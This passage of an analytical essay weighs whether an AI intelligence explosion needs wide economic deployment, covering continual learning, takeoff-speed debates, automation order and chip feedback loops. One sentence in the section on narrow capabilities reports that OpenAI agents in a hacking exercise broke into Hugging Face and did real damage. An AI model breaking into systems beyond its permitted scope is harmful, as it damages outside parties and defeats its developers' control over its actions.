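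Reed concludes that the data for superintelligence in most fields outside coding will become available only as companies deploy AI throughout the economy. He allows in a footnote that AI companies could instead rebuild parts of the economy themselves.

### Patel's broadly deployed explosion

Reed credits the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with an earlier version of his view, but Patel makes a different claim. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that current models lack continual learning, which the survey *Continual Learning* describes as learning continuously from new data without forgetting what came before. A chatbot may pick up a user's preferences during a long conversation, but it loses most of what it learned when the conversation ends. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt and then sending in a new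 student with the last one's notes, which wouldn't teach anyone to play no matter how good the notes became.

Suppose AI could learn on the job as people do. Companies would put copies of it to work across the economy, and the copies could pool what they had learned. If 10,000 copies each worked for a year, the combined system would have 10,000 years of experience, equal to 250 human careers of 40 years. Patel thinks such an AI might quickly become a superintelligence without further improvement in its algorithms. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

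Patel says this might happen even if AI never sets off an explosion by improving its own software. He describes a second route, whereas Reed argues that the first route can't reach general superintelligence. If an AI company built a generally superhuman system in isolation, Reed would be wrong, but a different company could still take Patel's route.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, goes further and expects continual learning to be the main driver of improvement after AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines roughly as AI that can automate 95 per cent of knowledge work. He describes a suggestion from Beren Millidge that specialised agents do jobs and bring what they learn back to a central model, which then trains on it in batches. He doesn't say that deployment is the only way to improve, and he expects continual learning to develop gradually, taking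 five to ten years to get from the first crude versions to human level.

By August 2026, Patel was more interested in how deployment would affect competition. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* points out that Anthropic used Mythos internally from February but didn't release it to the public until June. If models learned mainly from use, a rival with a slightly worse model could have spent those four months learning from customers. Companies would therefore feel pressure to release their best models early, whereas many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected the opposite. Patel also notes that merging millions of separately updated copies of a model into one, which his intelligence explosion depends on, may be harder than updating one customer's copy.

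### Narrow and broad capabilities

The distinction that Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow capabilities (for improving AI) and broad ones (for other work) allows a more exact statement of Reed's claim. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

E = a + b × c > 1

where a is again the effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement, but b and c now concern narrow capabilities alone. Broad capabilities don't appear in this condition at all.

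For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the gains in algorithms have to keep carrying over. Let m be the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. The growth rate of broad capabilities is then m times the growth rate of algorithms. Each time algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, their own growth rate changes by E − 1 per cent. But m may change too, by an amount that we can call z per cent. (Cunningham and colleagues call z a superelasticity, because it is the elasticity of an elasticity.) Broad capabilities accelerate only if the two changes add up to more than zero, which means

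E + z > 1

Suppose that E is 1.2 and z is −0.3. Algorithms accelerate because E is above 1, but growth in broad capabilities slows because E + z is 0.9, which is below 1. The table shows this case, assuming that at first algorithms improve by 10 per cent a month and half of each percentage gain carries over.

| Efficiency of algorithms (start = 1) | Monthly growth of algorithms | m | Monthly growth of broad capabilities | Level of broad capabilities (start = 1) |
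|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 5% | 1 |
| 32 | 20% | 0.18 | 3.5% | 2.9 |
| 1,024 | 40% | 0.06 | 2.5% | 4.3 |

If z stayed at −0.3, broad capabilities would never rise above about 5.3 times their starting level, however good the algorithms became. That is close to the outcome Reed describes, in which the lab's own measures rise sharply while the AI's usefulness elsewhere levels off. With a weaker bottleneck, such as z at −0.1, the sum would be 1.1 and broad capabilities would accelerate too, though more slowly than algorithms. A shortage of data therefore rules out a broad acceleration only if it is severe enough to outweigh the software loop.

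Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that z is close to zero for AI capabilities overall. They base this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. This is weak evidence against Reed. The index consists of benchmarks, which he thinks miss most of what matters, and companies were adding new data throughout the period. We can't tell from it what would happen to hard-to-grade skills in a lab with no outside data. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

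Another version of their model resembles the route Patel describes. More capable AI raises economic output, output generates data, and the data make AI more capable. This loop doesn't include improvements in algorithms, so it could in principle accelerate without them. Let y be the percentage gain in output from 1 per cent more capability, and d the percentage gain in capability from 1 per cent more data. Assuming that data accumulate in proportion to output, the loop accelerates on its own if y × d is above 1. If y is 1 and d is 0.3, the product is only 0.3. AI might still learn an enormous amount from its first few years of wide deployment, but the learning would slow down unless better algorithms or more hardware sustained it.

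### What a lab could learn without wide deployment

Reed's conclusion depends on the claim that an isolated lab can't replace experience in the economy. His critics suggest several ways a lab might do so. The most developed is to let models create and check their own practice. Chan and colleagues expect that by 2028 the supply of internet data will be growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies have already reduced their dependence on this data by having models attempt tasks and learn from whether they succeed.

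Some messier jobs might also be checkable if companies divide them up. Patel's example of a hard task is preparing a small business's taxes, which involves searching through emails, chasing invoices and deciding which expenses count. He argues training would be slow because an AI might work for two hours before anyone could see whether it had succeeded. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply on thezvi's blog, says most of this work consists of short steps that a company can check separately. This is plausible for taxes, which have written rules. It would be harder for a five-year business strategy, which might fail even if each step looked sensible.

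The same reply quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks reinforcement learning could work much like the way people learn on the job. People notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. Greenblatt says current AI learns less than people do from each experience and judges its own work less reliably, especially when it is trained to earn a good judgement. The second weakness is another case of Goodhart's problem. Greenblatt regards both weaknesses as differences of degree and says AI is improving on both.

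A lab might also discover continual learning by itself. Its AI could then leave the lab without every skill it needs and quickly learn the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* made this argument in response to Patel's June 2025 essay. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave the same odds for the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected automated research to speed up progress enough to bring an advance that seemed due in 2032 years earlier. Researchers at AI companies have been even more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026, Patel was still writing about continual learning as a future advance.

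Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. I don't think this follows, because a system can help design another system that does what it can't do itself. The engineers who built chess programs could not play as well as their programs.

Reed's own, better reply is to ask how researchers could tell that one learning method was better than another without a varied set of real problems to test it on. A lab could invent a programming language, write a new game or hold back all the data from some scientific field, and then measure how quickly each method learned. These problems would have to be varied and unfamiliar, but they would not have to come from paying customers. Reed could answer that a method which learns invented games quickly might still learn slowly from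 an angry client or a failing factory. The dispute then depends on how well learning ability transfers from test problems to real work, which arguments about missing market data cannot settle.

If such a method did work, narrow progress could suddenly become broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility themselves, and in their model z would be positive for a while. The new system would still need experience with customers and factories before it could do their work well, but deployment would follow the leap in ability instead of causing it.

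Less complete solutions might be enough for some jobs. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects that better written notes and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) will make a makeshift form of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Patel objects that notes can't carry skills that are hard to put into words. That seems right for playing the saxophone, but much less of a problem for a job that is mostly reading and writing.

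### Trials and wide deployment

Even if AI must learn from the real world, it may not have to work in a large part of it. Reed doubts that a future Claude could design a better military drone without advice from someone at the front and the chance to see its first prototypes crash, but a workshop, a test range and a few soldiers could provide both. Reed also agrees with the blogger Scott Alexander that the only informative test of an AI restaurant manager would be in a real restaurant, but even a test in twenty restaurants would be far from wide deployment.

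Reed recognises in his footnotes that an AI company could build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He replies that this would be slow and expensive, so the company's involvement in the real economy would still limit the pace of the explosion. He also passes on Herbie Bradley's argument that the tasks in an economy may change as AI spreads. If AI takes over the routine work of an insurance office, the remaining staff may start doing work that no one did before, and a company running trials elsewhere would have no data on it. This is a good reason to expect wide deployment to help AI take over the economy's jobs, but a weaker reason to think that AI needs wide deployment to develop a general ability to learn new jobs.

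Trials would also provide much of the benefit if the first copies learn the most. Patel thinks the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objects that many jobs involve many different rare problems, and that in work such as AI research even the billionth copy might come across something new.

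How much wide deployment speeds up learning depends on how rare the important problems are. Suppose each copy of an AI handles 100 cases a month, and one problem occurs once in a million cases. A trial with 1,000 copies would see 100,000 cases a month and have about a one in ten chance of encountering the problem. A million copies would encounter it about 100 times a month. The trial would probably find it eventually, but would take ten months on average. For problems this rare, wide deployment makes learning faster but is not strictly necessary, unless an intelligence explosion is defined as happening within a few months.

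Wide deployment also doesn't speed up feedback that takes a long time to arrive. If doctors need two years to see whether a treatment works, treating a million patients instead of a thousand gives a more precise answer, but it still takes two years. Reed himself writes that AI needs interaction with the world "in serial time", meaning that some steps have to follow others. Where such delays are the main obstacle, progress might be too slow to count as an explosion, whether or not AI is widely deployed.

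### Evidence on transfer from coding and mathematics

Evidence so far suggests that skill in coding and mathematics transfers unevenly to other work. Chan and colleagues say the key question is how widely learning from automatic checks will generalise. AI research suits this approach well because a system can quickly test a change and see whether it helps. In biology, progress may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

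AI companies' behaviour suggests that they don't rely on transfer. In his December 2025 essay, Patel quotes Millidge on the billions of dollars that companies spend on having doctors, scientists and other experts write questions and worked answers for their models. Patel argues that nobody would need to train a model on a consultant's PowerPoint slides to automate AI research. He infers that the companies expect their models to remain poor at generalising. But companies also want products to sell next year, and direct training may be the quickest way to get a model that is good at making slides. Another comment on Patel's essay makes a similar point about OpenAI hiring people from Wall Street to produce training data.

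Results in the wider economy are even harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Patel rejects the common explanation that firms are slow to adopt new technology. Following the researcher Steven Byrnes, he argues that skilled immigrants join an economy almost immediately, so AI that was truly like a skilled worker would too. That suggests the models of those years lacked broad abilities. However, most of those three years came before the agents that now do much of the work at AI companies, so the survey may understate what the newest models can do.

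There is some evidence that AI models have judgement beyond what automatic graders reward. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and others in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with ideas from human researchers. Chan and colleagues report that AI can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work out. But these results are about AI research, which models can learn about from a lot of written material. They don't show that a model trained mainly on code would become good at nursing or diplomacy.

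Reed says he has seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning generalises broadly. He found Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, unconvincing on this in an interview with Patel, because Amodei kept returning to an older kind of training. Around the time of GPT-2, models trained on a wide range of internet text began to do things they hadn't been trained to do. Training on a wide enough range of practice tasks might have the same effect. A comment on Patel's essay proposes testing this by checking whether models trained in more environments learn unfamiliar tasks faster after release, with no further training. Neither Reed nor Patel cites such an experiment, though its results would be better evidence than anecdotes about what companies buy.

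### General superintelligence and faster AI research

Reed gives good reasons to doubt that a company would have a generally superhuman system on the day it finished automating AI research. Its models would have practised AI research far more than anything else, and some of the knowledge needed for other work would exist only outside the company. If general superintelligence means already being better than every expert at every job, it probably requires a good deal of contact with the real economy. If it means being able to learn any job faster than a person could, the argument that such contact is necessary is much weaker, and depends on evidence nobody has yet produced about how well skills transfer from one kind of work to another. Under either definition, the argument does not show that AI must first do a large share of the world's work, since trials might teach it most of what it needs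 to know.

The argument is much weaker against an explosion in AI research alone. Reed grants that coding is an exception and that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. An AI company can learn from plenty of its own failed training runs, code reviews and research decisions, and Chan and colleagues say that no one else has comparable data on this work. The company could still run into Goodhart's law if it judged each new model only by benchmarks. But it could also give the model real research to do and see whether the next model arrives sooner, which is harder to fake than a test score.

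Reed suggests that AI policy's growing focus on internal deployment may therefore be misplaced. That conclusion is unsafe because narrow capabilities can do harm. Chan and colleagues say that AI could become superhuman in domains such as cyberspace and mathematics long before it does so generally. A system can practise breaking into computers on machines that its developer owns, with immediate feedback on whether it got in. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face were taking part in this kind of exercise, and they did real damage without knowing how to do ordinary jobs such as running a restaurant.

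## The argument that the wider economy will be automated first

Several economists and AI researchers expect AI to take over much of the wider economy's work before any AI can start an intelligence explosion. They think weaker systems will already have changed most people's jobs by then. This could be true even if an AI company could automate its research without learning anything from its customers or the wider economy.

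### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a stronger version of the claim in late 2008, in blog posts that later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden explosion in one place. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition, a "fast, local increase in capability", where fast means weeks or hours. During the debate he added that his main argument would still hold if the increase took two years.

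Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools. It sells almost nothing, uses each improvement to make the next, and stays closed until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart's team, which built computer tools in the 1960s to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated a computer mouse in public for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But its tools never seemed to make it radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use them.

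If Hanson was right, wide use helps cause progress rather than just preceding it. However, Engelbart's tools left nearly all of the thinking to a small group of people, whereas a company with millions of AI researchers would have its own large community of builders and users. Computer chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion might differ from such earlier loops because AI would do much more of the work of producing its successor.

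*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention helping people make the next. He thought successful firms would help others advance, because rivals copy leaked information, shared standards make copying easier, and suppliers gain when their customers do. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

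Yudkowsky replied that improvements would tend to stay where they were made. Two AI systems with different designs would store what they learned in different forms, so neither could easily use the other's knowledge. He thought similar barriers would make it hard to sell a change in one system's code to the owner of another. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out incompatible and then settle on standards. He thought commercial developers would try much harder than academics to make their systems compatible, and that AI would need a vast stock of content that no one working alone could supply.

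Hanson and Yudkowsky have both turned out to be partly right. Today's leading models learn from a huge amount of human writing, as Hanson thought AI would have to, and several companies have models of similar ability. But one general model can now do work that many specialised systems would have shared in the economy Yudkowsky took Hanson to be describing. We can't tell from this whether a fully automated research loop would stay inside one company.

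### Christiano's test

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a simpler reason to expect wide use first. A worse version of something is usually easier to build than a very good one, and a somewhat worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be very useful. People would therefore build and use the weaker systems first, and the most powerful ones would arrive in a world that AI had already transformed. He thought most technologies had followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

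Chimpanzees might seem to be another exception, because their brains are fairly similar to ours but they have had far less effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies would try to make every generation of their systems useful. Yudkowsky objected that a system could contain nearly all of its successor's technology and still have almost none of that successor's impact. He also expected regulation and slow institutions to keep the weaker systems out of much of the economy.

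To make the disagreement testable, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3 per cent growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards. Christiano later gave about a 30 per cent chance that a one-year doubling would come without an earlier four-year doubling.

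*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* questions whether AI would show up in economic output well before it became superintelligent. In an example from a reply to the paper, AI is a perfect substitute for people and AI output triples every year. The table shows this case, with people's output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI's output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
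| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The economy almost doubles over the first four years, then doubles in the fifth, so tripling every year is close to the dividing line between a slow and a fast takeoff. With slightly slower growth in AI's output, the takeoff would count as slow. If AI's output grew tenfold every year, total output would rise by only about an eighth in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

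In the table, AI produces less than 4 per cent of the world's output at the end of year 1 and half of it by the end of year 4, which is wide deployment. Even a takeoff close to the slow side of Christiano's line could therefore leave very little time between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and its taking over half the work.

Christiano's test also measures economic output rather than AI capability. A company could make ten years' worth of AI progress while the world economy grew at its usual rate, because it kept its best systems to itself or because customers took years to adopt them. That would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, but the test would not detect it until it affected the economy.

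### How much growth comes from research

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in detail that the wider economy will be automated first. They were responding to Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had emphasised what AI could do for science. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI able to do all research, and used for nothing else, would add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth. But they think using the same AI for ordinary work would be worth far more.

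Erdil and Barnett start with US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which rose by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. About 0.8 percentage points of this came from growth in total factor productivity, the part that economists can't attribute to more or better inputs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that research paid for by private firms contributed about 0.2 points. Erdil and Barnett also cite a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens that attributes a quarter of total factor productivity growth, or another 0.2 points, to public research. Research therefore contributed about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly 20 per cent.

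About half of the growth in labour productivity came from capital, such as machines and buildings. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Capital contributed about five times as much as private research. Erdil and Barnett check this estimate against US spending, which is about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research. If both have similar returns at the margin, we should expect capital to contribute about five times as much.

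A 1 per cent increase in the amount of labour in the US economy raises output by about 0.6 per cent. Erdil and Barnett estimate that this is about five times the effect of a 1 per cent increase in research. On those figures, doubling the labour supply would raise output by about half, while doubling research would raise it by about 9 per cent. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour, so if AI can replace both, most of the money to be made is in automating ordinary work.

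Official statistics may understate what research contributes, since much of its benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. Erdil and Barnett reply with an extreme case, based on a 2020 paper by Bloom and others, in which research causes all growth in total factor productivity. Even then, 1 per cent more research spending raises output by about 0.3 per cent, half as much as 1 per cent more labour does.

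This is good evidence about where most of AI's economic value will come from, but much weaker evidence about which work AI companies will automate first. Erdil and Barnett argue that firms have less reason to automate research because they capture only part of its value. But an AI company can capture an unusually large part, since it can keep a better training method secret and use it in its next model. The figures also describe past research across the whole economy, so we can't infer from them what would happen if the amount of research in one small industry rose a hundredfold within a year.

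Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automating AI research alone would speed up AI progress much. Earlier work at Epoch AI suggested that if a software feedback loop needed only researchers, it was about as likely as not to accelerate. Erdil and Barnett think it also needs experiments, and therefore compute. They know of no good estimate of how easily AI researchers could replace compute, so they use one for labour and capital in US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7. At that value, they say, the loop would die out before software became ten times as efficient.

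Evidence from factories may be a poor guide to AI labs. Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI companies ran from about zero to 2.58, with 0.7 well inside that range. Even at 0.7, a large, temporary acceleration is possible. If labour and compute have equal weight and compute is fixed, unlimited AI researchers could make research up to about five times as fast. At that speed, three years of progress would take about seven months. The pace would fall again as ideas got harder to find, but for a while it would closely resemble an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense.

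### Whether AI researchers could do most other jobs

Erdil and Barnett's argument about the order of automation depends on what researchers do at work. They took 14 tasks that the O*NET occupational survey lists for medical scientists, ranked by importance, and judged that six needed only abstract reasoning, which they took to include writing and coding. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, and the most important task overall was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they needed reasoning alone, complex use of a computer or physical presence. They report that much of the work in these jobs also requires more than reasoning.

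To replace a researcher completely, AI would have to run experiments, operate ordinary software, coordinate with colleagues and complete complicated projects. Erdil and Barnett argue that AI with all these abilities could already do most routine jobs. They therefore expect several waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale before AI can fully take over research. They call this a "general automation explosion".

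But AI researchers, unlike medical scientists, handle no toxic materials and do nearly all of their work on computers, so the list of abilities needed to automate their work is much shorter. AI that could use any software, work with colleagues and finish long projects could probably also do most of the office work at an insurance company, but it couldn't do the work of a plumber or a nurse. Applied to AI research, Erdil and Barnett's reasoning suggests that office work and AI research will become automatable at around the same time, which is a weaker conclusion than theirs.

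Yudkowsky used a similar premise in 2008 to argue for the opposite conclusion. He thought that replacing a person in one demanding job, such as biology research, would take a mind that could learn many other jobs. Expecting otherwise, he wrote, was like expecting a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He inferred that a single general system would improve itself, while Erdil and Barnett infer that AI will already be at work everywhere. The premise doesn't settle which conclusion is right, because it concerns what AI can do, and companies may take very different amounts of time to start using it.

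An intelligence explosion could come before the wider economy is automated, even if AI research and all other office work become automatable on the same day. An AI company that finished a model capable of both could put it to work on research immediately. An insurer would have to buy the model, connect it to old record systems, satisfy its regulator and decide what to do with its staff, which might take three years. If AI research ran ten times as fast during those years, the AI company would make thirty years of progress before the insurer finished installing the model.

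Chan and colleagues go further and suggest that AI research may become automatable before most other work. It is digital and fairly easy to measure, AI companies know it better than any other work, and automating it would give them a major advantage over their competitors. Chan and colleagues also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

Erdil and Barnett could accept much of this and still argue that the last few research tasks, such as deciding which project deserves a year of work, will need the same broad abilities as other jobs. That may be true of full automation, but by Amdahl's law, an explosion could begin while people still did a tenth of the work, as long as machines did the rest fast enough and didn't have to wait for hardware. AI could then become good enough to start an explosion well before it could do everything a researcher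 does.

### From invention to adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why useful technology often spreads slowly. They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these methods into products. Adoption occurs when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which its use spreads.

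Each stage has its own delays. Researchers tend to crowd around the same popular ideas, which can slow invention even as they publish more papers. Products take time because a system that usually works may still fail too often to sell. Self-driving cars performed impressively in tests many years before passengers could ride in one without a driver. People then have to learn what a product is good for, organisations have to change their procedures, and sometimes the law has to change too. In medicine and other dangerous work, someone must also show that the system is safe before anyone can rely on it.

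Electricity is the main historical example used to support this argument. Factory owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which also required new kinds of training and management. Electricity took about forty years to have much effect on productivity.

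Far fewer of these delays apply to an AI company that uses its own model. The people who build the model can start using it before it is a finished product, and most of their mistakes waste only some computing time. They don't have to persuade a hospital to adopt the model or rebuild a factory to use it, though their own experiments and training runs can still hold them up.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a sudden explosion, and they think people can remain in control of AI as it spreads over decades. But if they are right that adoption will be slow and wrong about how fast AI research can go, the explosion would come before wide deployment. Slow adoption is therefore evidence against Erdil and Barnett's view that the wider economy will be automated first, even though all four expect AI to change the economy gradually.

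### How far ordinary firms had got by late 2026

Outside the AI industry, use of AI was growing steadily in 2026 but was still limited. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI in 2031. Adoption often speeds up once a technology has proved itself, so this could easily happen sooner.

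The share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a firm that uses it to draft a few emails may count the same as one that has automated its accounts. For example, if a fifth of firms used AI for a tenth of their work on average, and all firms were the same size, AI would do about 2 per cent of the work in the economy, which is far from wide deployment.

Large companies were further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profits stayed at 37 per cent. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, since they expect firms to buy the technology well before reorganising their work around it. It could also mean that the agents were not yet good enough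 at the work.

At Anthropic, meanwhile, AI was leading about a quarter of the research by the company's own measure. That is a share of one company's work, whereas the Census figure is a share of all firms. The comparison probably understates the gap, because most of the firms counted in the Census figure would have given AI much less of their work. So far, then, automation has gone much further in AI research than in the wider economy, as Chan and colleagues would expect.

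AI research may have taken an early lead in automation partly because so much of it is programming, which AI also does for other companies. The harder parts of research might still take as long to automate as management or law. Erdil and Barnett's prediction was about AI that can replace researchers completely, which nobody had built by late 2026. Agents could still spread through offices over the next few years while AI companies struggle to automate the last part of their own work.

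The evidence therefore suggests that AI research will be largely automated before AI does most of the world's work. It is much less informative about full automation, and an explosion might begin at any point between the two.

### Why coming first is not the same as being necessary

Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about the order, wide deployment and the explosion could have the same cause. A model that gets better at finishing long projects becomes more useful to both insurers and AI researchers. If insurers adopted it first, perhaps because their work was easier, the explosion would come after wide deployment without depending on it.

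Christiano's argument has the same limit. He expects people to use weaker systems widely because they are useful, but this doesn't imply that developing stronger systems depends on that use. The world could meet his test for a slow takeoff even if AI companies learned nothing from their customers and didn't need the revenue to fund research.

If an intelligence explosion began while AI did only a few per cent of the world's work, that would show that wide deployment wasn't necessary. An explosion that came after wide deployment would not show that deployment was necessary, unless deployment had contributed something the AI company couldn't have got another way.

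For Hanson, that contribution was the small insights of a large community of users. Erdil and Barnett suggest it is hardware. If AI research ran short of compute, people would have to make more chips. Erdil and Barnett argue that AI could speed this up only if the chip industry and its suppliers used it widely.

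## Revenue, chips and factories as part of the feedback loop

AI could help make more chips, which would let an AI company run more experiments and train larger models. How far AI would have to spread through the economy depends on which part of chipmaking it took over. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production.

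The private company runs the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies like Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which builds machines for chip factories. Better chips make AI more capable, which improves its chip research. In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by mining and transporting the raw materials, then building and running the factories.

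| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main delay in each round | About three months to train a new model | Many months to put new technology into factories and print enough chips | Years to build new factories |
| Use of AI outside AI companies | None | Research departments of chip companies and their suppliers | Mines, transport, construction and factories, with robots |
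| Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Chance that it accelerates together with the earlier loops | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The percentages are rough estimates of what would happen after full automation, leaving out obstacles such as regulation and war. If we treat the last row as a series of nested cases, there is a 50 per cent chance that software alone is enough for acceleration, a further 25 per cent chance that AI must also automate chip research, and a further 15 per cent chance that it must automate chip production too. So on these estimates, there is a roughly even chance that acceleration requires some deployment outside AI companies.

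Chip production has the best odds of accelerating growth because robots can build more robots. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, even without better designs. Any improvement in the robots would make growth accelerate, unless raw materials became much harder to extract. The estimate for chip technology comes from historical data, in which each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a lower return from AI because it would increase only the thinking that goes into the research, but they still expect more than one doubling.

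They expect companies to automate the loops in the order shown in the table. Software comes first, for much the same reasons that Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated early. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but its tasks are more varied, its experiments are physical, and researchers learn much of what they know through apprenticeship. Chip production needs advanced robotics, where progress has been fairly slow.

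### How far AI would have to spread

Automating chip research would mean deploying AI in a small number of specialised firms, mostly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An AI company could supply them with a model under contract without ever releasing it to anyone else. The model would then be used outside the company that built it, but its deployment would still be very narrow.

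Chip production, by contrast, also depends on mining, construction and energy. If AI did most of the work in those industries, it would be doing a large share of the world's physical work. Even then, it might not be doing everyone's job, because companies could build automated mines and factories alongside the existing ones while schools and hospitals carried on much as before.

The production loop might not need capable robots at the start. *The industrial explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs people doing physical work, and argues that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In its second stage, robots replace the people, and the robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year.

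Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, similarly estimates from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. According to Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and calculates how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if labour were free.

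Doubling every year would be extraordinarily fast for an economy but slow for AI hardware, since the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022. It can grow that fast because the AI industry is still small enough to draw money, materials and workers from the rest of the economy. If chipmaking and its suppliers became most of the economy, they could grow only as fast as the economy did. So a robot economy that doubled every year might at first increase its stock of AI hardware by a smaller percentage each year than companies do now.

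This makes it harder for the production loop to cause an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use an estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, has recently grown tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. To fit three years of progress into four months, effective compute would have to double about every 12 days. They don't rule out doubling times of days in the long run, and point out that fruit fly populations, including the flies' brains, can double in days. But the production loop would start with factories that take years to build, so it would have to become enormously faster first.

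Software progress could provide that speed. In their "rapid" scenario, software becomes at least a million times as efficient within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips and building factories. Industrial expansion would then follow a software explosion instead of causing it. In their slower scenarios, AI becomes far more capable than people only after long delays and extensive industrial growth, which makes the claim that an explosion requires deployment much more plausible.

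They also estimate how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. Software could raise effective compute by about 13 factors of ten, chip technology by another six, and chip production by another five, or 14 if industry captured all the sun's energy from space. The software loop, which needs no customers, therefore has about as much room to improve as the other two combined, as long as industry stays on Earth.

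### Money as part of the loop

An AI company can get more chips by buying them, even if it doesn't use AI in a chip factory. Cunningham and colleagues include such purchases in their economic feedback loop, in which more capable AI increases output, and the extra output pays for computing hardware and generates data. Output can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue, so a single company can run this loop without noticeably affecting the wider economy.

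The money helps in two ways. More data and more compute for training make the next model more capable directly. More compute for experiments, and for running AI researchers, leads to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues combine both with the software loop in one condition for a self-sustaining acceleration:

(b × c)/(1 − a) + y × (t + d) + (b × y × (x + n))/(1 − a) > 1

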